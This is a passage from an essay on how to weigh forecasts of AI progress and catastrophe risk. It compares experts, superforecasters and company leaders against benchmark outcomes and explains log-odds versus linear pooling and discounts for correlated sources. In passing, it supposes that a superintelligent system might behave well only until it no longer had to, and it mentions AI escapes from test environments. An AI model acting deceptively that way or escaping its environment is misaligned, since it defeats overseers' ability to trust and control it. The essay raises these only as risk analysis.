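| LiveCodeBench Pro | 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| METR's 80% time horizon | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

On FrontierMath, Murphy and colleagues report that 23 percent of the experts expected a score of 90 percent or more by the end of 2030. AI passed that level more than four years before that date, so even most of these experts probably expected progress to be too slow. Members of the public had expected 50 percent. One expert with a low forecast had written that the fastest progress was already over.

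The LiveCodeBench miss is as large. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that a single new model reached the level the median expert had expected at the end of 2030. Todd, who sits on the panel, puts the best score at 53 percent by the end of 2025.

The time-horizon forecast shows that the problem persisted after a year of surprises. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best model's horizon was 1.5 hours, so the experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year implied a doubling about every seven months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. That was double the starting figure after less than three weeks, and about nine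 tenths of the median forecast with more than seven months of the year left.

In the same survey, the superforecasters expected models to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the experts expected it by 2030. Since the previous summer, the superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had. Someone who gives superforecasters less weight because their 2022 forecasts of AI progress were too slow may be adjusting for an error that the superforecasters have since corrected themselves.

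Todd's account of his own misses suggests why careful people kept underestimating AI progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also read gains in benchmark scores as percentage points rather than doublings. On a steady trend, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20, but someone who sees the first as a two-point gain will expect a score of 10 to rise only to 12.

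One group did much better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 2025 forecasts from 421 people, mostly followers of an AI newsletter. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. They were close on a test of machine learning research, somewhat too high on one of three other benchmarks and too low on the other two. Their forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was far too low, at $16 billion against an actual $30.4 billion.

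Some of them also gave 80 percent intervals. Across seven questions, 702 of 906 intervals, or 77 percent, contained the true value. The ice-sheet specialists who answered seed questions in their own field did far worse. The comparison favors the AI forecasters, since only the third or so of respondents who chose to give intervals are counted, and the forecasts covered only a year. Still, three quarters of these 421 people gave more than a 10 percent chance that machines able to do every human task would lead to something "extremely bad", which is roughly the leaders' view of the danger, so a high p(doom) doesn't prevent someone from forecasting AI well.

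### The Millennium Prize problem

The largest miss was in mathematics. Todd notes that in December 2024 the median ESPAI respondent expected AI to solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem 21 months later, in September 2026.

Forecasters who answered later also gave the event a low probability. LEAP's experts and superforecasters put it at about 20 percent by 2030, and Todd gave it 7 percent by the end of 2027. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would do it that year. The fact that it then happened doesn't by itself show that the forecast was wrong, because 5 percent events sometimes occur, but forecasters had already underestimated AI on many earlier questions.

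One LEAP panelist, Dan Mayland, came closer because he paid attention to a company leader. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving a Millennium Prize problem, later identified in press reports as Navier–Stokes, and might do so within a year or a year and a half. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Mayland says that this remark influenced his forecast more than anything else. He concluded that Hassabis probably wasn't exaggerating and gave a 40 percent chance by 2030, twice the panel's median.

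Murphy and colleagues report that many other panelists who gave high probabilities also cited Hassabis. Most of those who gave low probabilities either didn't mention him or dismissed what companies say about themselves. One of them quoted the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems.

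So an informal statement from an insider, with a deadline and a recognisable event, was better evidence than the panel's median or the view of the institution in charge of the prize. But Hassabis was only partly right, because his deadline ran out in July 2026 and a rival company produced the solution two months later. His sense of how close AI in general had come was very good, but if his confidence rested on DeepMind's own work with mathematicians, that work may have had little to do with the eventual result.

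This question also shows that a precise resolution rule can make a forecaster's score a poor measure of their understanding. Mayland notes that the LEAP question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay institute recognizes the solution, which happens at least two years after publication. He therefore gave 2 percent by 2027. The institute could recognize a proof released in September 2026 no earlier than late 2028, so his forecast will get a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004. Someone who foresaw the proof but gave 90 percent without reading the rules will score 0.81. The delay may also explain part of the panel's 20 percent for 2030, but it can't explain the 60 percent for 2040 or ESPAI's 2054.

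### What company leaders predicted

Todd concluded in October 2026 that, overall, superforecasters and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were the main group that had overestimated it, and only slightly. Someone who expected the leaders' predictions for the next six months to come true within six to 18 months would have done well.

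Todd has a stake in this question, because critics had accused him of falling for the chief executives' hype in an article he wrote in 2025. But he lists his own failures, and much of his evidence is published scores that anyone can look up.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found a similar result when they graded their own scenario of very fast AI progress, *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace they had described, and in July they raised that estimate to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, a year of predicted progress takes about 18 months. The scenario underestimated revenue, however. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $65 billion, according to Todd.

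Individual predictions by leaders look less impressive. According to Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026), Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. The prediction had a clear deadline, September 2025, but left unclear whether "code" meant all code or the code at companies like his own. Intelligibberish complains in *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) that the claim shrank to code "at Anthropic" after the deadline passed.

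Amodei's prediction failed on its date if it is read in the ordinary way, as a claim about code in general. He may have meant only code at his own company, but a scorer who chooses that narrower meaning after seeing the result gives him leniency that nobody gives a panel. A forecaster can also record that the wording allowed the narrower reading, and score Amodei's next prediction by whichever meaning he states in advance.

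Elon Musk's predictions are harder to interpret charitably. In May 2024, when asked how long it would be until artificial general intelligence, he said "next year". Late in 2024 he predicted AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. By early 2026 he had moved the date to the end of 2026. Even if a forecast that is postponed by a year every year eventually comes true, its date is almost useless to a forecaster.

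Amodei's most important dated prediction, that AI will be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, is still unresolved. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AI can outperform skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Assuming that happens, their median date was 2050. Amodei's definition is broader because it isn't confined to non-physical work. Even so, whether his prediction has come true by the end of 2027 will be a much better test of his judgment than a remark about code.

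### Which predictions get a score

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reaches a far harsher verdict than Todd's. By September 2026 the site had settled five predictions, one of which had come true. The failures included Amodei's prediction about code, Musk's about AI smarter than any human, one by OpenAI's Sam Altman about AI agents joining the workforce in 2025, and Hinton's old claim that AI would soon make radiologists unnecessary.

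Both verdicts can describe the same record. Suppose a leader predicts ten things for the next six months, and they happen after 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 months. A scorer who asks only whether each deadline was met will count three successes. Todd's rule, under which a six-month prediction may take as long as 18 months, fits all ten. Pass-or-fail scoring treats a prediction that came true a month late like one that never came true. This matters if the question is whether to believe a date, but much less if the question is about 2050.

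The site also aims to log the "loudest" public predictions, which tend to be those with the nearest dates. Most of them say that AI will do something by a certain time, so they can be wrong only by expecting it too early. Sceptics rarely make headlines with a dated prediction, so the site is likely to miss their errors. Todd notes that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics, and that the critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". A list that included Marcus's reply and the Clay president's remark would show errors by sceptics as well as by people who expected faster progress.

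Five settled cases are also very few, so one success is compatible with a true success rate of anything from 1 to about 70 percent. That success was the olympiad gold medal, which the XPT's superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance. A forecaster who gave every bold prediction a 20 percent chance would have scored better than both someone who believed them all and someone who gave them all 2 percent.

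A fair comparison would use remarks selected before anyone knew the results, such as every dated prediction that a fixed list of leaders made in one year, and answers from a panel asked the same questions at the time. Nobody seems to have made such a comparison. For now, Todd's scoring is the better guide to how far off the leaders usually are, and the ledger is a reminder not to take their dates literally.

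### Accuracy and views on long-run risk

If people who forecast well in the short run agreed about the long run, that would be some reason to adopt their p(doom). The XPT's organisers could check this because the same participants had answered both short-run and long-run questions. They divided the participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

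The test could have missed a weak relationship. Even if it included all 169 participants, random variation could produce or hide a correlation of about 0.15. Thirty-eight questions measure a person's skill only roughly, which makes any true correlation look smaller than it is. Many of the questions were about hydrogen, nuclear weapons or germs, so a participant with insight into AI could still have had a mediocre score. We can fairly conclude that the best forecasters in the tournament disagreed about the risk, but not that skill is irrelevant.

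This result also weakens an argument for lowering the experts' risk estimates. Among the XPT's AI experts, those who had been best at predicting other people's forecasts gave a much lower chance of AI catastrophe than the rest. If better judgment explained this difference, people who were good at predicting real events should also have given lower estimates, but they didn't.

On the AI questions alone, the experts, who were more worried, did better than the superforecasters. They gave higher probabilities to all four AI results in the table, and their median for AI catastrophe by 2100 was more than five times as high. But a belief in fast progress would produce both differences. Someone who expects AI to improve quickly will forecast higher scores, and will also see more time before 2100 in which powerful AI could do harm. The four results support the belief in fast progress, but they don't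 test what the experts think would happen once powerful AI exists.

More of the XPT's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. The institute hopes to learn whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead view the long-run risks differently from others, which would be more relevant than accuracy over three years.

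### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think no such track record could help. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

People usually estimate a probability by counting similar cases. An insurer estimates the chance that a driver will crash from the records of similar drivers, and choosing different records might change the estimate by a fifth. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence of whether someone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. The adversarial collaboration gives them some support, because its two camps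 started from different comparisons and ended with very different estimates.

A forecaster with no similar cases to learn from might still have a tested theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, so they can estimate how often large ones occur. There is no comparable law for AI risk, which depends on inventions and governments. Some people have tried to predict when powerful AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption weak, and even if it were correct, it wouldn't help predict whether people could control the AI.

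That leaves personal judgment, which a forecaster can defend only by pointing to past success. Narayanan and Kapoor use their examples of the alien landing and the trillion forecasts against that defence, and add that we would find out too late whether a forecast was right. They also point out that after months of debate in the XPT, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 0.25 percent or less and another quarter at 12 percent or more. They think the experts' written explanations contained the sort of speculation that anyone might offer about superintelligent machines.

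Their first point, that similar cases are lacking, is weaker than it looks, and they partly concede this by calling the lack a matter of degree. No country had left the euro before 2015, yet Tetlock argues that forecasters could treat a Greek exit as one of many failed negotiations or broken agreements, and superforecasters have a measurable record on questions of that kind. But their skill already suffered on questions about AI progress, which is much closer to ordinary politics than human extinction is, so it is hard to be confident that the skill would carry over to extinction.

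Narayanan and Kapoor also believe that the published estimates are probably too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and because in some circles a high p(doom) shows commitment to the cause. The superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, but that doesn't refute this argument, since someone can underestimate progress and still overestimate danger.

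The logarithmic scoring rule, which some forecasting sites use, doesn't reward forecasters for inflating a risk, contrary to another of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments. Under this rule, a person who gives zero to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score. The two infer that uncertain forecasters should choose the high end of their range. But if you think the true chance is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.01 percent, your best answer is the average, 0.505 percent. That looks like the high end because it is about half the higher figure and fifty times the lower one, but it is also your actual probability. If you had a thousand such questions, you should expect about five of the events to happen.

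### Replies to the objection

Policymakers have to act on some view of the risk, whether or not they write it down. A safety rule that costs $1 billion and cuts the risk of a $1 trillion disaster by a tenth would pay for itself if that risk were above 1 percent, because a tenth of 1 percent of $1 trillion is $1 billion. An official who rejects the rule while refusing to estimate the risk has acted as if the risk were below 1 percent.

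Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. In a comment on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that carried the essay, Aryeh Englander replies that if nobody can say how large the risk is, nobody can be confident that strict policies are unnecessary, and that governments should also ask whether their policies would be good enough if the risk is high. This seems right, and it supports using a range of estimates, but it gives no reason to trust any particular number within the range.

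The objection is also narrower than its title suggests, because Narayanan and Kapoor direct it at governments, which in a democracy owe people a justification for limiting their freedom. They say that forecasts of existential risk may help companies and other private decision makers, and they don't object to them as research. A forecaster who wants a personal estimate doesn't need to persuade a sceptical public, but still lacks the three foundations.

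Another reply is that forecasts of smaller harms can be scored. Four questions in Epoch AI's survey were about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the danger from its models. The median forecast probability of an increase was 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for models' ability to act autonomously, and 30 percent for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. It abolished the fourth category, persuasion, so that question could not be scored.

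The Brier score for those three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50 percent each time. Three questions are too few to prove much, but people who had forecast benchmarks well did not do well on these. Their worst miss was on weapons, where many had doubted that models could give real help to non-experts. A larger set of such questions, on attacks, accidents and escapes from test environments, would show within a few years whether any group can predict when dangerous abilities will cause damage.

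A good record of forecasting smaller AI incidents would still be weak evidence that someone can forecast a catastrophe. Astronomers can estimate how often large impacts happen from how often small ones do, because they know how the two are related. Nobody knows how the chance of an AI incident that does $100 billion of damage relates to the chance of one that kills 800 million people. Someone with a perfect record on the first could be badly wrong about the second, for example by not realising that a superintelligent system might behave well until it no longer had to.

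Conditional forecasts offer a third kind of check. Once the 2030 questions from the adversarial collaboration that Hadshar describes are resolved, outsiders can see whose near-term expectations were right, and whether the sceptics and the worried change their minds by as much as they said they would. If someone promised to become ten times as worried after some event, and then finds a reason not to, that is evidence about how they reason. Neither check shows whether the promised change was the right size.

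A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. LEAP has separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress, and at most one of them can be tested in 2030. Both put the risk of catastrophe by then at 1 percent or less, so the likely absence of a catastrophe will be little evidence for or against the one tested.

Malcolm Sharpe, another commenter on the essay, points out that a p(doom) also depends on assumptions about what people will do. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth and everyone was sure that a mission would deflect it, the risk of impact would be near zero, but cancelling the mission would be a terrible idea. An estimate that already allows for countermeasures can't show whether they are needed, so a policymaker needs one estimate with the policy and one without it.

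Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is working on ways to test such paired estimates using *Freeciv*, a computer game in which players build civilisations. The researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it forward many times, so they can compare the decision's true effect with a forecaster's prediction. About a year before Alexander wrote, AI models were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. A good result would show that a forecaster understands cause and effect in the game, but it would be only modest support for trusting the forecaster's estimates of AI catastrophe.

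### From the pace of progress to the risk

A good record on capabilities therefore bears on catastrophe mainly through the speed of AI progress, and the size of that effect can be estimated. LEAP's median expert put AI catastrophe by 2050 at 2 percent overall and at 5 percent if progress is rapid. Suppose a forecaster begins with those figures and a 20 percent chance of rapid progress. The risk without rapid progress must then be 1.25 percent:

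0.20 × 5 + 0.80 × 1.25 = 2

Now the forecaster looks at the results since 2022 and decides that they are three times as probable if progress is going to be rapid as they are otherwise. The odds of rapid progress go from 0.25 to 0.75, which is a probability of 43 percent, and the overall risk becomes

0.43 × 5 + 0.57 × 1.25 = 2.9

This calculation is only a rough guide, because medians don't combine exactly like this and the 20 percent is invented. In it, strong evidence of faster progress raises the estimated risk by less than half, and certainty about rapid progress would raise it only to 5 percent.

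Amodei's and Hassabis's forecasts of AI progress have been more accurate than most panels', so a forecaster has good reason to move toward their view of how fast AI will advance. Musk's forecasts deserve much less weight because he keeps renewing the same deadline. But raising an estimate of catastrophic risk from 5 percent to something like Amodei's 25 percent depends on beliefs about whether people can control very capable systems and how many would die if they can't. No benchmark result has tested those beliefs, whether held by company leaders or superforecasters.

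The surveys with slow timelines need a similar correction. A respondent who expected AI to solve a great mathematical problem in 2054, but then accepted that the date was 2026, should raise their risk estimate for 2050 even if they learned nothing new about how dangerous such systems are. This error affects ESPAI's question with no deadline less, because answers to that question already included the danger, however late respondents expected it to arrive.

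## Setting the weights and combining the estimates

After recording the remarks, judging the panels and checking the track records, a forecaster still has several numbers and needs one. There is no standard procedure for this. Jackson and colleagues count the combining of expert judgment with historical and experimental data among the open problems of AI risk modelling. The arithmetic is easy, though, and doing it in a fixed order makes it harder to pick whichever weights give a welcome answer:

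1. Fix one event and one deadline.
2. Discard every number that you can't match to them, however famous the speaker.
3. Group the sources that share information, and reduce each group to one estimate.
4. Set a weight for each group before calculating anything.
5. Pool the estimates.
6. Change the weights and the shakiest inputs, and see how far the answer moves.

This example concerns AI catastrophe by 2100. The median expert on the LEAP panel puts the probability at 5 percent. No leader has given a number for this event, but Hubinger's and Musk's remarks imply at least 10 percent, and a remark by Amodei implies at most 25 percent. The 20 percent used here for the leaders is therefore an assumption.

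Panel figures also need to match the event being estimated. In LEAP's ninth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a catastrophe from any cause as well as one caused by AI. On the assumption of rapid AI progress, the median for 2100 was 15 percent for any cause and 10 percent for AI. Using the first figure for AI risk would overstate the panel's estimate by five percentage points.

### Linear and log-odds pooling

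*Linear pooling* is an ordinary weighted average. If *L* is the leaders' probability, *P* is the panel's and *w* is the weight on the leaders, the combined probability is

*wL* + (1 − *w*)*P*

*Log-odds pooling* averages the logarithms of the odds instead. A probability *p* has odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so the combined log-odds are

*w* ln(*L*/(1 − *L*)) + (1 − *w*) ln(*P*/(1 − *P*))

The last step is to turn the result back into a probability. Take a weight of 25 percent on the leaders. Their 20 percent has odds of 0.25, with a logarithm of −1.386, and the panel's 5 percent has odds of 0.0526, with a logarithm of −2.944. The weighted average is

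0.25 × (−1.386) + 0.75 × (−2.944) = −2.555

That corresponds to odds of 0.0777 and a probability of 0.0777/1.0777, or 7.2 percent.

| Weight on leaders (20%) | Weight on panel (5%) | Log-odds pooling | Linear pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 5.8% | 6.5% |
| 25% | 75% | 7.2% | 8.75% |
| 50% | 50% | 10.3% | 12.5% |

When both estimates are below 50 percent and differ, log-odds pooling always gives a lower answer than linear pooling. It compares estimates by the ratio of their odds, so a step from 1 to 2 percent counts for nearly as much as one from 10 to 20 percent. The two methods' results can differ widely when the estimates are far apart. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of 0.1 percent and 50 percent, which log-odds pooling with equal weights combines into about 3 percent and linear pooling into about 25 percent.

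The choice of averaging method also changes the result in a real set of forecasts. Six members of the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated the chance that AI kills more than a million people in a single year within the next decade. Their estimates were 1, 2, 10, 16, 35 and 40 percent. The group published the log-odds average, about 10 percent. The median is 13 percent and the ordinary mean is 17 percent. All three are fair summaries of the six estimates, so a reader who uses the group's number needs to know which one it is.

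### What research says about choosing a rule

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the conditions under which each rule produces exactly the right probability. Linear pooling is right when only one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which. In the paper's example, a claim about "Cambridge" has a 30 percent chance of being true if the speaker means the English city and an 80 percent chance if the speaker means the one in Massachusetts. If both readings are equally likely, the answer is 55 percent. Likewise, someone who thinks there is a one in four chance that the leaders have the risk right, and a three in four chance that the panel does, should put the risk at 8.75 percent.

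The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends linear pooling with a similar case, in which one expert says 1 percent, another says 10 percent, and the listener has no idea whom to trust. Linear pooling gives 5.5 percent and log-odds pooling gives 3.2 percent. The post's argument is stronger if exactly one of the two experts is right, but a forecaster rarely believes that. The leaders and the panel could both be wrong, and the truth could lie between their estimates or outside that range.

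Log-odds pooling is right when, for example, both reports are based on the same evidence. But in that case, two well-calibrated people who started from the same view would give the same number, and any average would return it, so this case doesn't help us choose an average when two estimates differ by a factor of four.

Neither average is right when the sources have separate evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts have each seen one flip come up heads, so each gives the next flip a two-thirds chance of heads. If they saw the same flip, two thirds is the correct combined answer. If they saw different flips, there have been two heads and the correct answer is three quarters, but any average of their estimates is still two thirds. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event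 Forecasts* (2017) cites earlier work showing that linear pools are underconfident for similar reasons. The Good Judgment Project's adjustment away from 50 percent was a remedy for this underconfidence.

Tammet and colleagues give an exact formula for combining two estimates that rest on fully separate evidence. It multiplies the two sets of odds, then divides by the odds that both sources started from before they saw any evidence. For the leaders and the panel, that is 0.25 × 0.0526, or 0.0132, divided by the starting odds. The combined probability is 20 percent if both started from 5 percent, 57 percent if both started from 1 percent, and 1.3 percent if both started from 50 percent. Nobody knows whether the leaders and LEAP's experts share a starting point, or what it is if they do, and their evidence is certainly not separate. So the formula is unusable here, and an average is more sensible.

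Log-odds pooling has done well in practice, according to *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, but its advantage can be tiny. *ForecastBench* (2024), which introduced the test of AI forecasting skill, compared ways of combining three AI models' forecasts. The log-odds average had a Brier score of 0.194 and the median had 0.197, each with a margin of error above 0.02.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) calls its preference for log-odds averaging "empirical, not formal", and gives a practical reason for it. When a run of the system fails, the software records 50 percent. If four runs return 95 percent and a fifth fails, the ordinary average drops by 9 points and the log-odds average by only about 4. Surveys have a similar problem, since some people write "50%" to mean they have no idea. If four people answer 5 percent and a fifth answers 50 for that reason,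 the ordinary average is 14 percent and the log-odds average is 8.7.

Log-odds pooling has the opposite weakness, because very low answers can dominate the average. The college graduates gave AI extinction a 2 percent chance in one question format and a 1 in 30 million chance in another. With equal weights, the log-odds average of those two answers is about 1 in 38,000, whereas the linear average is 1 percent. A single answer of zero would pull the log-odds average to zero, however small its weight. A forecaster who uses this rule should therefore check for implausibly low answers before pooling.

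In the worked case, the choice of pooling rule changes the combined estimate by 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points. This is less than the effect of moving the leaders' weight from 10 to 50 percent, but it can still change a decision. Tammet and colleagues prove that, with equal weights, both averages always fall on the same side of 50 percent. They can fall on opposite sides of any other threshold. If an official would act on a risk above 8 percent and gives the leaders a quarter of the weight, the linear estimate is high enough to act on and the log-odds estimate is not. The official should treat this as a close call instead of looking for the correct rule.

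### The discount for shared information

Ten people who have read the same three essays provide much less information than ten people who have studied a question separately. Suppose *n* estimates have errors of the same typical size, with variance *v*, and the errors of any two have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is

*v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*

The average of *m* independent estimates would have a variance of *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that the group is worth:

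*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this discount to the statistician Leslie Kish, who published it in 1965. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) reached the same general conclusion, that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones.

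Ten statements with a correlation of 0.7 count as 10/7.3, or about 1.37, independent ones. Collecting more adds little, since a hundred would count as 1.42 and no number could count as more than 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

The correlation of 0.7 is an assumption, because measuring how errors correlate requires known outcomes, and there are none for AI catastrophe. The nearest measurements come from ordinary forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 settled questions to three AI models from different companies and found an average error correlation of 0.77. By the formula, the three count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. The models were older and were given only each question's title and background. All three also overstated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average, and averaging can't remove a shared bias. For human crowds, Spiro cites typical correlations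 of 0.1 to 0.3. Ten people count as 5.3 independent forecasters at a correlation of 0.1, and as 2.7 at 0.3.

Shared errors can wipe out most of the benefit of combining estimates. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) reports that a combination of many COVID-19 models reduced the average error by 34 percent compared with a simple baseline, while the best single model reduced it by 33 percent. The paper puts the theoretical gain from unbiased models with unrelated errors at 97 percent. That is too high because it divides the error by the number of models, whereas averaging independent errors reduces it only by the square root of that number. A gain of roughly 80 to 85 percent would be more realistic, which is still far above the 34 percent observed.

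Estimates of AI risk can become dependent in several ways:

- People share arguments. Most of the leaders and many of the worried experts reason from the same small literature about superintelligence, and many of the sceptics rely on a few common replies to it.
- Leaders' numbers reach survey respondents. A researcher with no firm view who has read that Amodei says 25 percent may give a higher answer than they otherwise would.
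- Forecasters read other forecasts. One of the Samotsvety six began by quoting the Metaculus crowd's 5 percent chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100.
- AI forecasters, including the models in AIRO, can read all of these.
- The same person turns up twice. Eli Lifland contributed to Samotsvety's estimates and also co-wrote *AI 2027*, so the two are partly one opinion.

There is less evidence of influence in the other direction, from AI models to people. Spiro looked at 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT came out. After allowing for the crowd's usual movement toward the truth, he found no significant shift toward the forecasts AI models would have produced. But the study had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it doesn't rule one out.

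Repeated remarks by one person should be discounted even more. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* cites research showing that averaging one person's repeated guesses helps less than averaging guesses from different people.

### From the discount to a weight

Performance weighting needs seed questions that resemble the target. Without them, the discount for correlated errors offers a cruder way to set starting weights. Suppose about 300 experts answer a LEAP question, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, in the middle of the range for human crowds. They count as 300/(1 + 299 × 0.2), or about 4.9 independent people. Ten leaders whose errors have a correlation of 0.7 count as about 1.4. If a typical leader is as accurate as a typical panelist, the leaders' share of the total weight is 1.4/(1.4 + 4.9), or about 22 percent.

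| Correlation among panelists | Panel counts as | Weight on leaders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.7 people | 12% |
| 0.2 | 4.9 people | 22% |
| 0.3 | 3.3 people | 29% |
| 0.7 | 1.4 people | 49% |

The last row may be more realistic than it looks. The range of 0.1 to 0.3 comes from ordinary questions, on which people have different information. Hardly anyone has private evidence about AI catastrophe, and panelists could easily share one large error, such as assuming the world always changes slowly. With a correlation of 0.7, a panel of 300 people deserves no more weight than the ten leaders.

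The calculation also assumes that leaders and panelists are equally good judges and that the two groups' errors are unrelated. Forecasters should lower the weight on leaders' estimates if they think reporters mostly quote alarming people, and raise it if they think insiders know more.

The discount also helps identify which sources are worth adding. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) tested combinations of AI models on 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament and found that the best combinations joined models that were accurate and made different mistakes. An eleventh remark from someone at a leading AI company would add almost nothing to the first ten, but a careful estimate from someone outside both groups who understands the subject could add a good deal.

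### Varying the inputs

The weight and the leaders' 20 percent estimate are among the doubtful inputs. The next table keeps the panel's estimate at 5 percent and uses log-odds pooling.

| Leaders' comparable figure | 10% weight | 25% weight | 50% weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.4% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 7.2% | 10.3% |
| 40% | 6.4% | 9.0% | 15.8% |

Quadrupling the leaders' figure raises the combined estimate by only one percentage point if that figure has a weight of 10 percent, but more than doubles the estimate if the weight is 50 percent. A forecaster who has settled on a low weight therefore needn't spend long deciding what Amodei meant.

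The choice of expert panel affects the combined estimate more than the weight given to the leaders, so it deserves more care. With a 25 percent weight on the leaders' estimate of 20 percent, pooling it with the XPT superforecasters' 2.13 percent gives 3.9 percent, while pooling it with the 12 percent from the tournament's AI experts gives 13.7 percent. That gap is about twice as wide as the one produced by changing the leaders' weight from 10 to 50 percent.

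### Using leaders only as evidence about the pace of AI

A forecaster can also ignore the leaders' risk figures and use only what they say about the pace of AI, as in the earlier calculation for 2050. For 2100, LEAP's medians are 2 percent with slow progress and 10 percent with rapid progress. If the forecaster gives rapid progress a 25 percent chance, and slow progress the rest, the estimate is

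0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4

If the leaders' predictions then persuade the forecaster that rapid progress has a 75 percent chance, it becomes

0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8

The estimate doubles even with no weight on anyone's p(doom). One of the Samotsvety forecasters reasoned similarly, giving a 40 percent chance of superintelligence within ten years, and a 70 percent chance of a million deaths from AI if it arrives by then and 20 percent if it doesn't. The overall chance of a million deaths is then 40 percent, which matches the highest of the six answers.

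Raising the probability of rapid progress from 25 to 75 percent takes strong evidence. The odds rise from 1/3 to 3, so the evidence must be nine times as probable under rapid progress as under slow progress. Evidence three times as probable would give a 50 percent chance and an estimate of 6. LEAP's rapid scenario also covers physical tasks, and a forecaster can't learn much about those from mathematical proofs or from leaders' statements about software.

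Even 25 percent may be too high, judging by the panel's own forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave a 25 percent chance that AI will outperform skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work by 2039, assuming it does so before 2100. Combined with the 80 percent chance that it happens before 2100, that implies about a 20 percent chance by 2039, even though this milestone requires no physical work and allows nine more years.

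The results of 4 and 8 percent are approximate for two reasons. The calculation includes no figure for the case where progress falls between the two scenarios, and medians can't be combined like ordinary probabilities, as an example with three invented experts shows.

| Expert | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Chance of rapid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10% | 10% | 1.9% |
| B | 2% | 4% | 25% | 2.5% |
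| C | 5% | 40% | 60% | 26% |
| Median | 2% | 10% | 25% | 2.5% |

Mixing the medians in the last row gives 4 percent, but the experts' median overall risk is 2.5 percent. Mixing can also give too low a figure. LEAP's overall median is 5 percent, and reproducing it from the 2 and 10 percent figures would require a 37.5 percent chance of rapid progress, much higher than the panel's timelines suggest. The direction and rough size of the change are more reliable than either endpoint.

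Even certainty about rapid progress can't take this estimate above 10 percent.

### Three weighting policies

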